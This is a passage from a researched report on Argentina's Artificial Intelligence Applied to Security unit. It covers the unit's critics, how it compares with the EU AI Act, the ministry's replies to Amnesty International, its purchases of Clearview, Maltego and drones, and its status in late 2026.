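In September 2025 Bullrich said that the ministry's new drones were for criminal investigations, not demonstrations, but Amnesty International found television footage from six months earlier of federal police flying one during a protest outside Congress. In February 2026 the Federal Police published a video in which officers described using drones at demonstrations. Bullrich was right that the drones themselves have no facial recognition, but an officer in the video said that their zoom helps identify people later.

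### Discrimination and secrecy

The seven organisations behind the August 2024 request were CELS, the Argentine branch of Amnesty, Access Now, Democracia en Red, Vía Libre, ODIA and the security-policy institute ILSED. They sent Bullrich 17 numbered questions, most with several parts, and requested answers within 15 working days. They asked which historical records would train the prediction software, whether a person would review its results, and whether anyone had studied its potential to discriminate. They also asked whether the unit would use the city of Buenos Aires's cameras, how long it would keep images and who owned the servers.

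Critics base their concern about discrimination on the feedback loop in police data and on the right to equality in the same human-rights treaties. Macha added that when an automated system makes a mistake, it can be hard to establish who is responsible. Riquert argues that a defendant's constitutional right to a defence includes checking the evidence, which is impossible if a supplier keeps its algorithm as a trade secret.

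González Bellengeri did not address discrimination in his interview. He responded to the criticism about secrecy by saying that the unit was still being set up and that the ministry had not yet chosen the software or the analysts. That answer was fair in July 2024 but poor by 2026, when Amnesty International was still asking the ministry to publish the unit's structure, budget, suppliers and technical criteria.

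Because Bullrich had cited foreign experience as a model, the organisations also asked whether she had considered the European Union's AI Act. The prohibitions in Article 5 of the Act are narrower than the debate in Argentina often suggests.

| Practice | Rule in Article 5 | Nearest function of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Prohibited if based solely on profiling or personality traits; systems may support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime | (d) and (f), with no such limit |
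| Predicting where crime will occur | Not prohibited | (d) |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Prohibited except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes | (c), for any wanted person |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | Prohibited | (b), with no rule on where images come from |
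| Matching a stored image during an investigation | Not prohibited | (b) |

In their request, the organisations called the rule on predicting individual crime a general prohibition and quoted it without the exception for human assessments. But a European police force could lawfully do some of what Bullrich assigned to the unit, including place-based prediction. For live facial recognition, it would need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when it would have to apply for it within 24 hours. It would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and could not take an adverse decision based only on the system's output. The Argentine resolution has no equivalent conditions.

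The Act does not bind Argentina, and of the countries Bullrich named, only France is in the EU. El Cronista noted that France used AI cameras at the 2024 Olympics to detect abandoned packages and crowding, under a law that extended the state's surveillance powers for the Games. The French example supports using AI in policing, but it is an awkward model for Bullrich because it also supports Agost Carreño's demand for a statute.

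### What the critics want done

The unit's critics disagree about the remedy. Biasi and colleagues want Congress to annul the resolution and ultimately to dissolve all the state's repressive and espionage bodies. Agost Carreño wanted legislation, while Macha and the seven organisations began by asking for information.

CELS and Vía Libre later took a harder line. In Derechos Digitales' *Aporte conjunto a la Convocatoria de Aportaciones* (2025), a joint submission to a UN rapporteur, they called for an indefinite moratorium on AI in counter-terrorism until states end the secrecy around it and strengthen the law. They wanted a complete ban on predictive systems where human rights are at stake, because a statistical pattern in a group is weak evidence of what one member will do. They thought AI might be acceptable for analysing money flows in terrorist-financing investigations. By that reasoning,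 the financial half of function (k) would be less objectionable than (d) or (f), although the submission is about counter-terrorism, not the UIAAS.

In 2026, Amnesty International recommended that Argentina ban predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance, and suspend any other surveillance technology that lacks a specific legal basis, an impact assessment or outside oversight. It also recommended that the state get a judge's authorisation before any surveillance that could affect individual rights, and that people be able to learn, as far as the law permits, that the state has watched them. Amnesty proposed that oversight bodies, civil society and technical experts review the unit's scope and agree on criteria for regulating it, but did not ask for the unit to be abolished.

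A law from Congress would not necessarily satisfy the groups that want a ban. Derechos Digitales counted more than 200 AI bills in Latin American legislatures in 2024 and 2025, and found that the general ones largely copy the European approach, including its exceptions for live biometric identification. A law that followed this approach would answer Agost Carreño's objection but legalise some of what Amnesty wants Argentina to prohibit.

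## Has the unit been put to work?

### The ministry's replies

The most direct evidence on whether the UIAAS has ever operated comes from the Security Ministry's replies to Amnesty International. Amnesty sent the ministry three requests for state records under Law 27.275, Argentina's law on access to public information, and two of them asked about the unit.

The first request, of 8 May 2025, covered the unit's operation, rules, budget and activities. The ministry answered on 26 June, eleven months after Bullrich signed the resolution. It said that it was still drafting the unit's rules and coordinating the work with the federal forces, and that they were evaluating together how to "optimize the functional dynamics and organizational structure of the UIAAS". It gave no other substantive details. The ministry would presumably have mentioned any results it had, although the unit could have done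 some work before it had internal rules, with officers on loan following the cyber-patrolling protocol.

Amnesty asked again on 19 December 2025, this time about the unit's structure, activities, recruitment, purchases and international cooperation. On 2 February 2026 the ministry replied that the Naval Prefecture, the Gendarmerie, the Airport Security Police and the Federal Prison Service "have no active systems or records relating to UIAAS". A force that had sent representatives to the unit would presumably have some record of it, so the reply suggests that these four never really joined. But "records" could mean database entries rather than paperwork, in which case they may have joined.

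The reply does not mention the fifth force, the Federal Police, which is the one most likely to have something to report. It uses facial recognition in criminal cases and flies drones at demonstrations, and its statute has explicitly allowed it to patrol social media since June 2025. It may be missing from the reply because it does have systems or records for the unit, or only because it did not answer the ministry. It is also unclear from the reply what the Directorate itself holds.

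The ministry could be using tools that it has not disclosed. It refused to discuss cyber-patrolling in its June 2025 reply and withheld part of its answer on facial recognition under the national-security exception in Law 27.275. However, Amnesty does not report that the ministry claimed secrecy over the unit's rules or structure. The ministry described the unit as still being organised, which is probably true because it is a slightly embarrassing admission.

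### A second body in the same Directorate

Seven weeks after creating the UIAAS, Bullrich set up another body with some of the same work, a cyber centre of the federal forces known as CS5. She created it through the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 914/2024* (2024), which she signed on 12 September. CS5 belongs to the same Directorate as the UIAAS and draws its officers from the same five forces. Its main job is to help the courts with investigations that need specialised technical skills, but it is also assigned cyber-patrolling under the 2024 protocol.

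On paper, CS5 is much closer to a working police body than the UIAAS. It has sections for crime prevention, high-tech investigation, technical support and digital forensics. A serving senior officer coordinates it, and its officers work full-time for two years, with a possible extension. Bullrich gave the forces 60 days to choose them. CS5 also replaced a cybercrime centre that had existed since 2022, so it may well have inherited staff and equipment. In the preamble, Bullrich cites the cyber-patrolling protocol but not the resolution that created the UIAAS.

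In January 2025 she relaunched ForCIC, the Directorate's programme for cybersecurity and cybercrime investigation, through the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 19/2025* (2025). She placed CS5 and the ministry's computer-incident team within the programme and again did not mention the UIAAS. The Directorate could therefore be doing a good deal of cyber-patrolling without the unit's involvement.

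### What the ministry bought

Amnesty International examined five sets of purchases that the ministry made between August 2024 and December 2025. They cost about 1.23 million US dollars in total.

| Date of order | Purchase | Price (US dollars) | How awarded | Directorate's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August and 19 September 2024 | 69 compact drones | 551,685 | Public tender | None reported |
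| 13 November 2024 | NOSIS credit data, 12 months | 17,864 | Direct award | None reported |
| 15 October 2025 | Maltego licence, 12 months | 239,013 | Direct award | Involved in the purchase |
| 29 October 2025 | Clearview AI licence, 12 months | 33,500 | Direct award | Involved in the purchase |
| 1 and 23 December 2025 | 11 ground stations for tethered drones | 391,325 | Public tender | None reported |

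Just over three-quarters of the money went on drones and their ground stations. The two purchases that involved the Directorate came to about 273,000 dollars. These are small sums for nationwide surveillance. By comparison, the six contracts Amnesty examined for the city of Buenos Aires, mostly for its camera network, came to about 48 million dollars. But a licence's price is a poor measure of its reach, as the ministry's cheapest software tool shows.

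Clearview AI compares a photograph with more than 70 billion images of faces collected from public websites, such as news pages, social media and galleries of police mugshots. The ministry wanted it for "instantly identifying a person through a photograph", and placed its order nine days after opening the purchase. The tool would serve function (b), the comparison of images. Data-protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined the company, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros for collecting and using biometric data without a valid legal basis.

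The ministry bought the Clearview licence for ForCIC, so the most likely users are the investigators in CS5, which is part of that programme. The Directorate could also give the UIAAS access.

In June 2025 the ministry told Amnesty, without naming a supplier, that specialist Federal Police officers run images from open judicial investigations through a facial recognition system, with court authorisation. It denied that this was "an online system that is permanently live on the streets", and described the software's result as one indicator for an expert to consider. The ministry bought the Clearview licence four months later, so its answer must refer to another system. If the answer was accurate, the Federal Police were not using the live recognition that function (c) permits. In August 2026 JURIST reported that no evidence had surfaced of anyone using Clearview specifically to identify protesters.

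Maltego is a platform for open-source intelligence. An analyst enters a starting point, such as a name, email address or account, and the software searches connected sources and diagrams the links it finds. The ministry's specification required more than 100 open sources, including social media, the dark web, personal contact details and cryptocurrency data. It also required AI-assisted profiling and real-time monitoring. These capabilities are close to functions (a), (f) and (j). The specification included a way to audit the platform's use, so the ministry should be able to show an outside auditor what its analysts have searched for.

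The October 2025 contract renewed and upgraded the licence, so the ministry already had one. The renewal is weak evidence that somebody uses the platform, since the ministry would be unlikely to pay 239,013 dollars for a tool that nobody used. But the ministry bought it to strengthen the federal forces' analysis in general, and its users could be in CS5 or in the forces themselves.

NOSIS is an Argentine company that sells credit, commercial and asset information about people and businesses. The ministry's specification lists the service's main uses as assessing credit risk and checking business backgrounds. Amnesty suggests that the service could supplement open-source surveillance, but accepts that it could also have administrative uses. The price, under 18,000 dollars, makes it seem at least as likely that the ministry wanted the subscription to check its own suppliers.

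None of this shows that the UIAAS uses any of the tools. Its parent Directorate took part in two of the purchases, so the unit could probably get access to those tools. The total is also a poor guide to what the ministry owns overall, because Amnesty selected a sample from the public procurement platform, where secret contracts do not appear.

There is even less evidence that the unit has used crime prediction, since Amnesty found no detailed record of any software purchase for it. The ministry might not need to buy any, because a programmer can build a simple prediction model with free tools. But the model would need crime records, analysts and commanders willing to send patrols where it predicted crime. Four of the five forces apparently had no active system connected with the unit.

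### Drones at demonstrations

The evidence of use is best for the drones. The ministry bought two models from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, the Matrice 30T and the Mavic 3T. Both have thermal cameras and can follow people and vehicles automatically. In December 2025 it added ground stations for drones on a cable, which can supply power and keep a drone in the air far longer than a battery would.

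Footage from the news channel A24 shows Federal Police officers operating a Matrice 30T drone outside Congress during the protest of 19 March 2025. Amnesty International identifies it as one of the drones bought in 2024. The footage contradicts Bullrich's assurance in September 2025 that the drones were not for demonstrations.

On 28 February 2026, the Federal Police published a video they had filmed during a demonstration. In it, officers from the force's aerial video division explain that at such events they send live images to their commanders over the mobile network or by satellite.

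Bullrich may have been describing why the ministry bought the drones, but her answer was wrong about how police used them. Amnesty calls the practice systematic. Two videos are weak evidence for that, although the officers in the second describe demonstrations as a normal part of their work.

The connection with facial recognition is less direct, because whoever receives the images would have to run them through separate software. Amnesty asked the ministry how it processes and stores the images, and the ministry refused to answer, citing national security. This evidence also shows no sign of the UIAAS. The Federal Police have their own drone crews, who could do all of this even if Bullrich had never created the unit.

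### Similar powers for other bodies

Since July 2024 the government has issued several other rules that cover much of the unit's work. The first was Resolution 1234/2024, a protocol for facial recognition and comparison that the ministry issued in November 2024. According to Amnesty International, specialists from the federal forces wrote it. It covers managing databases, training staff, submitting images to experts and checking that the images are good enough to compare. The resolution on the UIAAS has no such rules, so the protocol partly fills that gap. But it covers only retrospective recognition, so the unit's power to analyse live camera footage still has no specific rules.

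The new Federal Police statute of June 2025, Decree 383/2025, authorised online patrols, created a Federal Department of Investigations within the force, and directed the police to acquire information and forensic technology. The police therefore no longer need the UIAAS to justify buying AI tools or monitoring social media.

A month later, the ministry issued Resolution 828/2025, which sets rules for officers who investigate crimes online under false identities. Each agent receives an invented biography, which the ministry registers under a code and classifies as secret. The national registry of persons provides matching documents if necessary. CS5 and the federal forces create a stock of false online profiles for the agents to use. Such undercover work goes well beyond cyber-patrolling. The ministry again gave an online task to CS5 rather than to the UIAAS.

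The most far-reaching change concerned the intelligence services, which the government had already reorganised in July 2024. Decree 941/2025, of 31 December 2025, created a Federal Cyber-intelligence Agency to produce intelligence on "actors, events, risks, opportunities, and threats" in cyberspace that may affect national security and other interests. The decree defines all intelligence activities as covert and requires other public bodies to give information to the intelligence system. It also lets intelligence agents apprehend people in some circumstances, including when they catch them committing a crime, but the agents must then notify the police immediately.

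Milei issued this as an emergency decree, without a debate in Congress. JURIST reports that the Association for Civil Rights (ADC), an Argentine rights group, considers it unconstitutional. ADC argues that the president may use such decrees only when Congress cannot convene or there is a genuine emergency, and that this one unlawfully gives intelligence agents a police power by letting them detain people. If the new agency took over some of the monitoring that Bullrich assigned to the UIAAS, outsiders would probably learn even less about it than they do now because of the secrecy rule.

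A repeal of Resolution 710/2024 would therefore change less than it might have in 2024. The Federal Police could still patrol social media, compare faces during an investigation and fly drones, and CS5 could continue its online investigations. The main losses would be the express permissions for the functions critics object to most: analysing camera footage live, predicting crimes from past records and building profiles of suspects from many sources.

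### The position in late 2026

The resolution still appears to be in force. In August 2026, JURIST described the unit's powers in the present tense, and Amnesty International was asking the ministry to publish details about the unit rather than treating it as closed. Neither mentioned a repeal.

It is less clear whether the unit still has a place in the ministry's structure. The Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Planilla anexa al artículo 5° (Anexo II)* lists what each office does. It is undated, but evidently later than September 2024 because it mentions CS5. It gives the Directorate ten duties, including helping to run CS5 and the computer-incident team, but none of them mentions the UIAAS.

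The unit may still exist despite the omission. In the preamble published by the Boletín Oficial (2024), Bullrich describes working units as dynamic structures that can adapt to change, and officials may see no need to list one formally. But CS5 was also created by a ministerial resolution, and it is on the list. The simplest explanation is that the Directorate has built its work around CS5, and the UIAAS has done little of what it is permitted to do.

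Bullrich is no longer security minister. JURIST's report on the Amnesty study includes no comment from her successor on the unit, only the ministry's earlier position that the Federal Police use facial recognition in active judicial investigations. Amnesty asked the national and city governments, Clearview AI and Maltego to respond to its findings, but only Maltego had replied by the time the study came out.

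Neither Amnesty nor JURIST reports a court ruling on the unit. Both instead discuss the case against the city of Buenos Aires over its use of facial recognition to find fugitives. Public criticism has also widened beyond the unit. In September 2026, Perfil's *La vigilancia de Javier Milei y Jorge Macri*, an opinion piece on the study, treated the national government's drones and software and the city's cameras as parts of the same expansion of surveillance.
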